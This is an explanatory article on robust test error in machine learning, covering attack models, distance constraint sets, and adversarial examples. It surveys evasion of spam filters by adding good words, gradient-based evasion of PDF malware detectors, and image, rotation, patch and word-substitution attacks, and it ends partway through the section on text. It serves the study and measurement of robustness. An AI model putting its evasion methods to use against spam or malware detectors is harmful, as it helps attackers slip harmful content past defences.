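# Robust test error: attack models, constraint sets, and the difference between changing a decision and causing a wrong one

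## Classifiers, test error and perturbed inputs

Robust test error measures how often a classifier fails when someone may tamper with its inputs. It is the share of test inputs for which some permitted modification leads to a prediction that differs from the original input's correct label. Machine learning researchers report it, most often for image classifiers, alongside ordinary test error, which covers only unmodified inputs. Several other measures with the same purpose can give very different numbers for the same classifier.

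### Classifiers and test error

A classifier is a function h that assigns one label h(x), called its prediction or decision, to every input x. A spam filter labels an email "spam" or "legitimate", and a digit reader labels a small picture with one of ten digits. Both take their input as a list of numbers. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so it becomes a list of 784 grey values, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A simple spam filter uses a list with one entry for each word in its vocabulary, 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not.

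Developers train most classifiers today by collecting inputs, attaching a recorded label y to each, and running an algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its predictions agree with most of the labels. A classifier can memorise its training examples, so agreement with their labels is weak evidence that it will label new inputs correctly. Developers therefore keep a separate set of labelled inputs, the test set, out of training. Test error is the fraction of pairs (x, y) in the test set for which the classifier's prediction h(x) differs from y. A filter that mislabels 96 of 2,893 test messages has a test error of 3.3%.

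Test error matters because it is a good estimate of the error rate on new inputs. The theory assumes a distribution, which fixes how probable each input is, and treats the test set as independent draws from it. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, write the error rate as Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], the probability that the prediction h(x) on a fresh draw x differs from its true label c(x). On test inputs, the recorded label y stands in for c(x). If a classifier gets 2% of 10,000 test images wrong, its error rate on new images from the same distribution very probably lies between 1.7% and 2.3%.

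Test error is a reliable estimate of a classifier's error rate on new inputs only if those inputs come from the same distribution as the test set. Someone who chooses inputs to cause errors breaks that condition, and the estimate then no longer predicts how often the classifier will be wrong.

### How researchers found the problem

The first evidence came from spam filters. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the subject to 2004 and to a study of email, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), though many later papers date it to 2014, when work on image networks drew wide attention. The filter in the 2004 study was a naive Bayes classifier. It gives each word a score according to how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. On unmodified mail it missed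 94 of 481 spam messages and wrongly blocked 2 of 2,412 legitimate ones, which is the 3.3% test error above. Dalvi and colleagues then let a simulated spammer, who knew all the scores, add up to 20 words to each message. The spammer's best choice was to add the words with the most legitimate scores. The filter then missed all 481 spam messages, although its test error on unmodified mail was still 3.3%.

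A real spammer would rarely know the scores. A year later, Lowd and Meek showed in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that an attacker without them could still get half of the blocked spam past either of two filters by adding 150 words or fewer. They chose the words by comparing public collections of ordinary English with public collections of spam. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 30 words. The words had to be well chosen, since adding random dictionary words made a message look slightly more like spam.

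In 2013 two groups extended this from word lists to other kinds of classifiers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), exploited the smooth numerical score that many classifiers compute before assigning a label. Their attack repeatedly makes the small change to the input that lowers the score fastest, until it reaches a limit on the total modification. They tried it on detectors of malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords to a file but could not safely remove any. Five to ten additions got nearly every malicious file past a linear detector, which adds up weighted keyword counts. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their scores were almost flat over large regions, which left the search with no slope to follow. Adding a term that drew the search towards files resembling legitimate ones improved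 the results.

The second group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing. One of their digit classifiers had a test error of 2%. Its error rose to 100% on test images with changes computed for that classifier, but only to 2.2% on images with random noise of about the same size. The changes were hard to see in photographs, and AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, labelled a whole row of altered photographs "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues called the altered images adversarial examples, a term still in use.

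Szegedy and colleagues found that the weak spots of two digit classifiers partly overlapped, which is evidence against blaming a quirk of a single badly trained network. They trained the second classifier on a separate half of the data and gave it the images they had made to fool the first. It got 5.9% of them wrong, modestly above its usual 2.1%. When they enlarged the changes by about 60%, its error rose to 43%, while random noise of the enlarged size produced an error of 2.7%.

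### Measuring the distance between two inputs

So far we have judged by eye whether a change is "small". To compare attacks, researchers need a number for how far a modified input x' lies from the original x, and three such numbers are in common use. As an example, consider a picture of three pixels with grey values (0.2, 0.5, 0.7). Brightening every pixel by 0.2 gives version A, (0.4, 0.7, 0.9). Brightening only the first pixel, by 0.3, gives version B, (0.5, 0.5, 0.7).

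| Distance from the original | How to compute it | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any single entry | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the root | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| ℓ0 | number of entries that changed | 3 | 1 |

Version A is closer to the original under ℓ∞, and version B is closer under the other two measures, so which picture is more like the original depends on the measure. A limit of 0.25 would allow only A under ℓ∞ and neither version under ℓ2.

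The spam experiments in effect used ℓ0, since they counted added words. Szegedy and colleagues minimised ℓ2. The root-mean-square change to their digit images was about 0.06 per pixel, which over 784 pixels gives an ℓ2 distance of roughly 1.7, compared with 28 between an all-black image and an all-white one. Most work since then uses ℓ2 or ℓ∞. A common limit for photographs is an ℓ∞ distance of 4/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 4 steps out of 255. Changes this small can still cause current classifiers to make many errors. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives figures for a network trained specifically to withstand them, which labelled 79.1% of unmodified photographs correctly, but only 53.1% after a standard set of attacks had searched for changes within the limit.

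Whether a real attacker would respect any of these limits is a separate matter, which belongs to the choice of constraint set.

### Errors that are rare and close at the same time

In the digit results, only 2 images in 100 cause an error, yet there is an error right beside every image. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors might be "of extremely low probability" and still lie near virtually every test case, much as the rational numbers lie among the real numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) turns this analogy into a toy classifier on the real line that is wrong on every rational number and right everywhere else. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability one, so the test error is zero, yet there are errors arbitrarily close to that number. The example shows that low test error is compatible with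 errors near every input, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange function.

High dimension explains much of why errors can lie so close to correctly classified inputs, even when the classifier's function is not strange. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the simplest case. Suppose a flat boundary separates the inputs a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong, and a 32 × 32 colour image, made up of 3,072 numbers, is on the correct side. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added to each number. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across it, and that component is also normal with standard deviation 0.1. If 1% of the noisy copies are misclassified, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away, an ℓ2 distance of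 0.23. The full noise vector is much longer, about 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54, because it adds up over thousands of directions that don't affect the prediction. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary therefore reaches an error more than 20 times closer to the image than the typical noisy copy. If the image had only three numbers, the typical noise would have length 0.17 and the attacker would have no such advantage.

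In several real networks that Ford and colleagues measured, the nearest errors that an attack could find were at roughly the distances this calculation predicts, even though real networks do not have flat boundaries.

The cleanest example for errors on noise-free inputs uses artificial data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.3. After 50 million training points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved each point along its own sphere, so that the true label could not change, still found errors. The nearest error to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25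 apart.

They also proved that no classifier for this task can do much better. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, this bound is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million, so making errors a hundred thousand times rarer only slightly more than doubles the bound.

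How far this carries over to photographs is unsettled, because they are not spread evenly like points on a sphere. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the space of possible images each class of real images takes up. The share shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose. When they put their estimates into a related theorem, its lower bound on the chance of an adversarial example fell below zero, which made it uninformative. Still, in attacks on 192 trained networks, higher resolution went with smaller changes per pixel. For a network built on the image encoder CLIP and trained to sort photographs of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change that sufficed for 90% of the images fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. But the larger pictures have 39 times as many pixels,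 so the ℓ2 distance roughly doubled, and whether they count as easier to attack again depends on the measure used. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the smaller changes per pixel are due to the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

Whatever the cause, a test set cannot reveal these errors, because random draws almost never hit them. Finding them requires searching around each test input, after first deciding what to search for.

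### What the prediction must differ from

In some of these experiments, the correct label of the modified input is easy to decide. A sales pitch with 20 harmless words added at the end is still spam, and a point moved along its sphere stays on that sphere. Ford and colleagues assumed that a modified image keeps the original's label, which is reasonable when nobody can see the difference.

One picture made by Biggio and colleagues fits that assumption less well. They started from a handwritten 3 that a classifier had recognised correctly, and ran the version of their attack that draws the input towards typical examples of the other class. The classifier's prediction changed to 7, which differed from the label recorded for the original, but the final picture looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. If a person who saw only that picture would also call it a 7, it is hard to say what the classifier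 got wrong.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, remarked that the literature had no consistent definition of an adversarial example. Every definition compares the prediction for the modified input, h(x'), with some label, and Diochnos and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the choice of that label. It can be the earlier prediction h(x), the true label c(x) of the original input, or the true label c(x') of the modified one.

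## How robust test error is defined

Robust test error compares the prediction for the modified input with the label recorded for the original one. Take a test set of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). For each input xᵢ, the constraint set S(xᵢ) contains every input x' that the attacker may submit in its place. Then

robust test error = (1/n) · Σᵢ max { 1[h(x') ≠ yᵢ] : x' ∈ S(xᵢ) }

The term 1[h(x') ≠ yᵢ] equals 1 if the prediction h(x') differs from the recorded label yᵢ, and 0 if they agree. The maximum over S(xᵢ) equals 1 if at least one permitted replacement causes an error. The sum counts the test inputs that the attacker can turn into errors, and dividing by n gives their share of the test set.

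For example, suppose inputs are single numbers, the classifier labels a number positive if it is above 0 and negative otherwise, and the attacker may shift each number by at most 0.5.

| Input | Recorded label | Permitted replacements | Wrong at first? | Wrong for some replacement? | Share of replacements that cause an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | negative | −2.5 to −1.5 | no | no | 0% |
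| −0.4 | negative | −0.9 to 0.1 | no | yes | 10% |
| 0.2 | negative | −0.3 to 0.7 | yes | yes | 70% |
| 0.3 | positive | −0.2 to 0.8 | no | yes | 20% |
| 1.5 | positive | 1.0 to 2.0 | no | no | 0% |

The test error is 20%, because the classifier mislabels one of the five numbers before any attack. The robust test error is 60%, because the attacker can cause an error on three of the five. Random shifts within the limit would produce an average error of 20%, the mean of the last column, which is the same as with no shift. The input −0.4 counts in full towards robust test error even though only a tenth of its permitted replacements cause an error.

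### Fresh inputs and general losses

For new inputs, the corresponding quantity is the probability that a random pair (x, y) from the distribution has some x' in S(x) with h(x') ≠ y. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) and *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) both define it this way for any constraint set, so the set need not be based on a distance. The label after the ≠ sign is worth checking in each paper, because it can vary even within one. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) uses the modified input's own label in its introduction and the original input's label in its formal definition.

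Each test pair contributes either 0 or 1, so robust test error estimates this probability just as test error estimates the ordinary error rate. With 10,000 test inputs, the estimate is usually within one percentage point, provided that every maximum is computed correctly, which is hard for neural networks.

The test inputs must also be absent from the training data. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network to resist ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labelled nearly all of its training images correctly even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. It labelled about 87% of unmodified test images correctly, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that such a gap can be unavoidable when data are scarce. In a model with two overlapping Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, a single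 training example can be enough for an ordinary error of 1%, while a comparable robust error at a fixed radius requires roughly √d examples.

Training requires a version of the formula with a smoother measure of failure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as choosing the classifier's parameters θ to minimise

E[ max { L(θ, x', y) : x' ∈ S(x) } ]

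where E is the average over the distribution and L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's scores move away from the correct label. If L is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this is the robust error again. But that loss is flat almost everywhere, so it gives a training algorithm no direction in which to adjust θ. The usual substitute is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label.

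Mądry and colleagues point out that a small worst-case loss guarantees that no permitted attack will fool the network. If a prediction is wrong, some other label is at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct label's probability p is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69. The robust error is therefore at most the average worst-case loss divided by 0.69. An average of 0.069 limits the robust error to 10%, and the average must be close to zero to guarantee that almost no attacks succeed.

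Robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that do well under the worst values of uncertain data, used this min–max form long before adversarial examples were studied. Mądry and colleagues trace it back to the statistician Abraham Wald. It also applies beyond classifiers. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) use the same "there exists" definition for a method that predicts a range for a numerical outcome. Their attacker may alter the outcome as well as the input, and if no change is permitted, their adversarial risk becomes the ordinary risk.

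### The parts of an attack model

Mądry and colleagues specify an attack model by its set of permitted changes. Security researchers usually include more. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Gilmer and colleagues, in their critique of the field's rules, also consider where the starting input comes from and who moves first. Only some of these parts affect the formula's value.

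| Part of the attack model | Typical choices | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | any error, or one specific error | the condition h(x') ≠ y |
| Permitted changes | a distance limit, or a list of allowed edits | the set S(x) |
| Starting input | a random draw, or the attacker's own choice | the average over test inputs |
| Order of play | the classifier is fixed first, or the attack is | the maximum for a given h |
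| Knowledge | full, partial or none | none |
| Computing effort | limited or unlimited | none |

An attacker who wants a specific prediction needs a different condition for success. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an untargeted attack succeeds when the prediction differs from y, and a targeted attack succeeds when the prediction equals a chosen label t. For inputs whose label is not t, every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so targeted error cannot exceed untargeted error. The difference matters when most errors are useless to the attacker. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives the example of an intruder at a secure building with face recognition, who gains nothing from being mistaken for another person without access.

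Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, let any selection of errors count. In a table, they mark each confusion that matters, such as malware labelled harmless, with a 1 and the rest with a 0. Their error rate covers only inputs from classes with at least one 1. It includes every such input that their method fails to prove safe, so it can overstate the number of real weaknesses.

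Averaging over test inputs assumes that the attacker is given a random starting input and can't switch to another. This describes an attacker who needs to get one particular message past a filter, but a spammer who only needs to get any one advertisement through can try several. If the robust error is 1% and the attacker can draw 100 independent starting inputs, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who can choose the starting input freely needs only one weak input among those available.

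The formula also assumes that the attacker moves last, choosing x' after the classifier and the input are fixed. If attackers had to commit to a procedure before the developers built the classifier, the modified inputs would follow a fixed distribution. Gilmer and colleagues note that the developers would then have a considerable advantage, because they could collect samples from that distribution and train on them.

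An attacker's knowledge and computing effort affect only the chance of finding an x' that exists. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and see the results. Grey-box attackers fall in between. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacker knowledge, describes attacks as a formal game in which some functions give the attacker information and a separate function determines whether the attack succeeded.

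Results from Mądry and colleagues show how much an attacker's knowledge can matter. Their CIFAR10 network kept an accuracy of 46% against white-box attacks and 64% against weaker black-box ones. The network has a single robust test error, which is at least 54% because the white-box attacks produced errors on that share of the images. The black-box attacks missed many of these errors. Higher reported robustness against the stronger attacker would be suspicious, since an attacker with full knowledge can always imitate one with less. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion and treat it as a sign of an incomplete search.

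*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computing effort as a separate limit on attackers. A definition could include this limit by counting only errors that an efficient algorithm can find, as cryptographers consider only attackers with realistic computing time. Robust test error instead counts every error in S(x), including those that nobody could find in practice.

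### What follows from taking a maximum

If the attacker gains options and loses none, each set S(x) grows or stays the same. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so the robust test error of a given classifier never falls. In particular, it never falls as the radius ε grows.

This comparison requires one constraint set to lie inside the other. An ℓ2 ball of radius ε lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, so the ℓ∞ version of the error is at least as high. Carlini and colleagues consider a defence claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, and an attack that succeeds with ℓ∞ changes below 0.1. For images made up of 3,072 numbers, neither set contains the other. Changing every number by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 distance of 5.5, which is over the defence's limit, while changing a single number by 1 is within the ℓ2 limit but ten times the ℓ∞ limit. As Carlini and colleagues conclude,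 the attack is useful to know about but does not refute the claim.

If S(x) contains x itself, robust test error is also at least as high as test error, because the attacker can leave a misclassified input alone. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) states this for distance limits and adds that the two are equal at ε = 0. The difference between them is the boundary error, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but the attacker can make it misclassify. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) writes this as robust error = natural error + boundary error, where natural error is the error without an attacker. In the example with five numbers, that is 60% = 20% + 40%.

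Two classifiers can therefore have the same robust test error for different reasons. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that gives every input the same label has a robust test error of 50% at any radius, and all of it is ordinary test error. Another classifier might label every unmodified input correctly and still have a robust test error of 50%, all of it boundary error.

The inequality can fail if the attacker has to change the input. Suppose the attacker in the example had to shift every number down by between 0.3 and 0.5. The misclassified input 0.2 would then always end up below 0, where the classifier labels it correctly.

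### An exact calculation for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the input's entries, w·x, with a threshold, one can calculate the maximum exactly. Let the attacker add a change δ in which no entry exceeds ε in size. The score then moves by w·δ = Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ. Each term is at most ε|wⱼ| in size, so the score moves by at most

ε · Σⱼ |wⱼ| = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm of w, is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker reaches this limit by changing every entry by the full ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, or the reverse to lower the score. The robust test error is therefore the share of test inputs that are already misclassified or whose scores lie within ε‖w‖₁ of the threshold, apart from exact ties. If pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, the attacker may not quite reach the limit, but cannot exceed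 it.

For a 32 × 32 colour image, with 3,072 weights of +1 or −1 and ε = 8/255, the attacker can move the score by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. If the attacker changed every entry by the same 8/255 but chose the signs at random, most of the terms would cancel, and the typical movement would be √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.7. Choosing the signs deliberately moves the score about 55 times as far, with the same size of change to each entry. The same effect makes random noise a poor way to find errors in high dimensions.

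Whether 96 is large depends on the spread of scores among real images. If pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 14, and the attacker could push nearly every image across a threshold set at the average score. This is only a rough guide, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent.

The largest movement is different for other constraint sets. Under an ℓ2 limit, it is ε times the ordinary length of w. Under an ℓ0 limit, as in the spam study by Dalvi and colleagues, it is the sum of the k largest movements that single entries can produce, where k is the number of entries the attacker may change.

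For some data, rounding the inputs before the linear classifier removes the problem entirely. Schmidt and colleagues studied inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1. Rounding each entry to +1 or −1 according to its sign undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1. Every x' in S(x) then gets the same prediction as x, so the robust error equals the ordinary error. MNIST images are close to this case because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. On MNIST, a thresholding layer alone gave almost the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1.

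### Distance to the nearest error

When S(x) is a ball of radius ε, robust test error can be described equivalently in terms of distances. Each test input has a distance to the nearest x' that the classifier labels differently from y, and this distance is 0 if the input is already misclassified. The robust test error at radius ε is the share of inputs whose distance is at most ε, apart from borderline cases at exactly ε. A full list of distances therefore gives the robust test error at every radius.

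Carlini and colleagues note that researchers often report the mean or median of these distances instead of an error at one radius. The two kinds of summary can rank models differently, as in this example with four test inputs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to the nearest error | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 3, 3 |
| Robust test error at radius 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| Robust test error at radius 2 | 100% | 50% |
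| Mean distance | 1 | 1.5 |

Model A is better than model B at radius 0.5 but worse at radius 2. Model B has the larger mean distance, although it gets half of the unmodified inputs wrong. The mean equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against radius, so it counts radii that may be far larger than a real attacker would use. If the two distances of 3 were 30, the mean would rise to 15, but the results at both radii in the table would stay the same. The mean is infinite for a classifier that gives every input the same label, because the inputs it gets right have no errors at any distance.

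Diochnos and colleagues calculated both quantities for classifiers of random strings of n bits, judging each output against the modified string's own label. For any such classifier with an error of 1%, and for large n, an attacker who may change up to 1.17√n bits in each string can raise the error to 50%, and one who may change up to 2.34√n can raise it to 99%. For strings of 10,000 bits, these limits are 117 and 234 bits. If only the average number of changes is limited, an average of 1.17√n per string is enough to make the classifier wrong on every string.

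### One change for all inputs

The formula lets the attacker choose a separate change for each input. Some attackers have to use the same change every time, such as someone who sticks a transparent film over a camera lens. Their best result is

max over δ of (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ + δ) ≠ yᵢ]

where the maximum now stands outside the average. This can never exceed the robust test error, and it can be much lower. Suppose the test inputs are −0.5, labelled negative, and 0.5, labelled positive, with the classifier's threshold at 0 and a radius of 1. An attacker with separate changes can move −0.5 up and 0.5 down across the threshold, for a robust test error of 100%. A shared change moves both inputs in the same direction, so it can cause at most one error, or 50%.

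One change per class would be enough to get back to 100% here, as it would for any linear classifier with two classes. The best ℓ∞ change to an input depends only on the signs of the weights and on whether the attacker wants to raise or lower the score, so it is the same for every input with the same label. Schmidt and colleagues also needed only one change per class in their Gaussian model to prove a lower bound on the number of training examples robustness requires. Their bound therefore holds even against an attacker who does not adapt the change to the classifier.

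### Attackers who move whole distributions

The population version of the formula raises a technical problem that a finite test set does not. The probability that an attacker can cause an error is defined only if the set of inputs where that is possible can be assigned a probability. If A is the region where the classifier gives a wrong label for some class, that set consists of every point within ε of A.

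Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, show that this definition can fail. Probability theory usually assigns probabilities to Borel sets, which can be built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. For every radius ε > 0, there is a Borel set A for which the set of points within ε of A is not Borel, so it has no probability in the usual framework. They also show that in ordinary d-dimensional space, the definition can be repaired by using a slightly larger family, the Lebesgue measurable sets, because if A belongs to this family, so does the set of points within ε of A. The problem never arises when A is open or closed, which covers any two-class classifier that applies a threshold to a continuous score. It matters mainly for theorems about all possible classifiers, and Pydi and Jog report that neglecting it has led to incorrect proofs.

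Pydi and Jog's other main result is that four kinds of attacker achieve exactly the same error against a two-class classifier with a Borel decision region. The first replaces each input with the worst point within ε. The second follows a fixed rule that maps each input and label to a new input, and the third may use a random rule. The fourth replaces each class's distribution with one that can be reached without moving any probability further than ε. Randomness therefore doesn't help the attacker, and theorems about distributions shifted in this way are also theorems about robust error.

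The equivalence depends on limiting how far each grain moves. If the limit applied only to the average distance, the attacker could use the whole allowance on a few inputs. Model A in the table above, with all four distances equal to 1, has a robust test error of 0% at radius 0.5. An attacker limited to an average distance of 0.5 could move two of Model A's inputs by 1, leave the other two alone, and cause an error of 50%.

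Pydi and Jog also compare the error when the developer moves first with the error when the attacker does. In the earlier example, with inputs −0.5 and 0.5 and radius 1, the developer may now choose any classifier. If the developer moves first, the best choice is to give every input the same label, for a robust error of 50%. If the attacker moves first, moving both classes to 0 makes them indistinguishable, so the developer still gets half of them wrong. Pydi and Jog prove that, for two classes in d-dimensional space, the best achievable error is always the same in both orders.

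This seems to contradict Gilmer and colleagues, who consider seeing the attack first a great advantage for the developer, but the theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly. The attacker commits to the worst possible pair of distributions, and the developer can choose any decision region. A real attacker who commits first has usually tuned the attack to an earlier classifier, and retraining can defeat that attack.

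## Constraint sets: which changes the attacker may make

The formula for robust test error works for any constraint set S(x), so whoever uses it has to choose one. A useful set contains the inputs a real attacker could submit in place of x, and only inputs for which y is still the right label. Carlini and colleagues point out that limits on distance assume that a small change does not alter the true class, and therefore that a changed prediction must be wrong.

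S(x) cannot both include everything the attacker can do and preserve the true label when the attacker doesn't care what happens to that label. Someone who can repaint a whole picture can turn a cat into a dog. If S(x) includes the repainted picture, the formula counts the correct prediction "dog" as an error. Restricting S(x) to faint changes keeps the true label the same but leaves out most of what this attacker can do. A spammer creates no such conflict, because a message without the sales pitch is not worth sending, and every message with the pitch is still spam. S(x) is still hard to specify for spam, because nobody has a formula for "all messages that still sell the product".

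### Balls around an image

Most research on images uses balls. For ℓ∞, the set is

S(x) = { x' : |x'ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x'ⱼ ≤ 1 for every entry j }

The second condition keeps the pixel values valid. At ε = 0.3, a grey pixel of 0.5 may take any value from 0.2 to 0.8, but a black pixel may only take values from 0 to 0.3. An ℓ2 or ℓ0 constraint replaces the first condition with a limit on the ℓ2 or ℓ0 distance and keeps the second. Some researchers also use ℓ1, which limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes, Σⱼ|x'ⱼ − xⱼ|.

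The table shows the most that each ball permits on a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values.

| Constraint set | Largest change to one value | Largest ℓ2 distance | Largest ℓ1 distance | Values that may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 0.03 | 1.74 | 96 | 3,072 |
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 28 | 3,072 |
| ℓ1, radius 12 | 1 | 3.5 | 12 | 3,072 |
| ℓ0, 10 values | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 |

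The largest ℓ∞ change moves all 3,072 values by 8/255, so its ℓ2 length is √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the common ℓ2 radius of 0.5. But an attacker with the ℓ2 limit can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times what the ℓ∞ limit allows. *S2O* (2026) pairs an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 with 8/255. The maximum ℓ2 lengths in each pair are similar, but the two limits still allow different changes.

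None of these distances measures what people see. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch, both with an ℓ2 length of 19. One is noise that a viewer can't see, and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the norm ball as a description of an attacker, not a full theory of visual similarity.

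### Rotations, shifts and patches

Balls can also leave out changes that people would consider minor. Suppose a digit 1 is a white stroke, 20 pixels tall and 2 wide, on a black background. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels from white to black and 20 from black to white. The ℓ2 distance is √40, or about 6.3, and the ℓ∞ distance is 1. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to include the shifted digit therefore contains every possible image.

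Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, limit the transformation instead. They rotate the image by an angle θ around its centre and then shift it by (a, b), so that the pixel at (u, v) moves to

(u cos θ − v sin θ + a, u sin θ + v cos θ + b)

The attacker could rotate each image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR10. The attack tried 5 × 5 shifts and 31 angles per image, or 775 combinations. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR10, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

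The set of rotations and shifts has only three dimensions, so a tester can cover it reasonably well with a grid. The ℓ∞ ball at 8/255 allows up to 17 levels for each of 3,072 stored colour values, or up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images, so testers search it by following the slope of the loss. This method works well for pixel changes, but Engstrom and colleagues found it unreliable for rotations and shifts. They also found that robustness to pixel changes did not make a model robust to rotations and shifts.

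A patch attack replaces one small region of the image with anything the attacker likes:

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here p is any valid image, and the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. On a 32 × 32 image, a 5 × 5 patch covers 25 of 1,024 pixels and fits in 784 positions. The set is an ℓ0 ball restricted to changes in which the pixels lie together, as they would under a sticker. The change is easy to see, and the original label is sure to remain correct only if the patch is too small to hide the object.

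A perceptual distance is meant to measure similarity directly. It compares two images by ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖, where φ(x) is a list of features, usually taken from inside a trained neural network. Such a distance could in principle accept the shifted digit and reject the pineapple. Gilmer and colleagues consider this approach circular because the best such distances rely on deep networks, whose robustness is in question. If φ misses a difference that people notice, the set will contain images that look nothing like the original.

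### Programs and text

For malware, the natural set is every program that does the same harm as the original, however large the change. Gilmer and colleagues mention, for example, viruses that encrypt their harmful part and randomise the routine that decrypts it. Some defences instead assume that the attacker can change only a limited number of entries in a list of features that the defender extracts from the program. Gilmer and colleagues think it implausible that malware authors would keep to such a limit.

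A tester can also restrict the attacker to edits that are known to be safe. The add-only rule for keywords in the 2013 experiment on malicious PDF files, combined with a limit k on the number of additions, gives

S(x) = { x' : x'ⱼ ≥ xⱼ for every j, and Σⱼ(x'ⱼ − xⱼ) ≤ k }

where xⱼ counts how often keyword j occurs. This set covers only a small part of what a malware author could do, but the files in it should still work.

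The most common constraint set for text allows word substitutions. Each word wᵢ has a list L(wᵢ) of permitted replacements that includes the word itself, and S(x) contains every text made by replacing each wᵢ with a word from L(wᵢ), sometimes with a limit on how many words change. With no such limit, a ten-word text with five alternatives for each word gives 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, texts.

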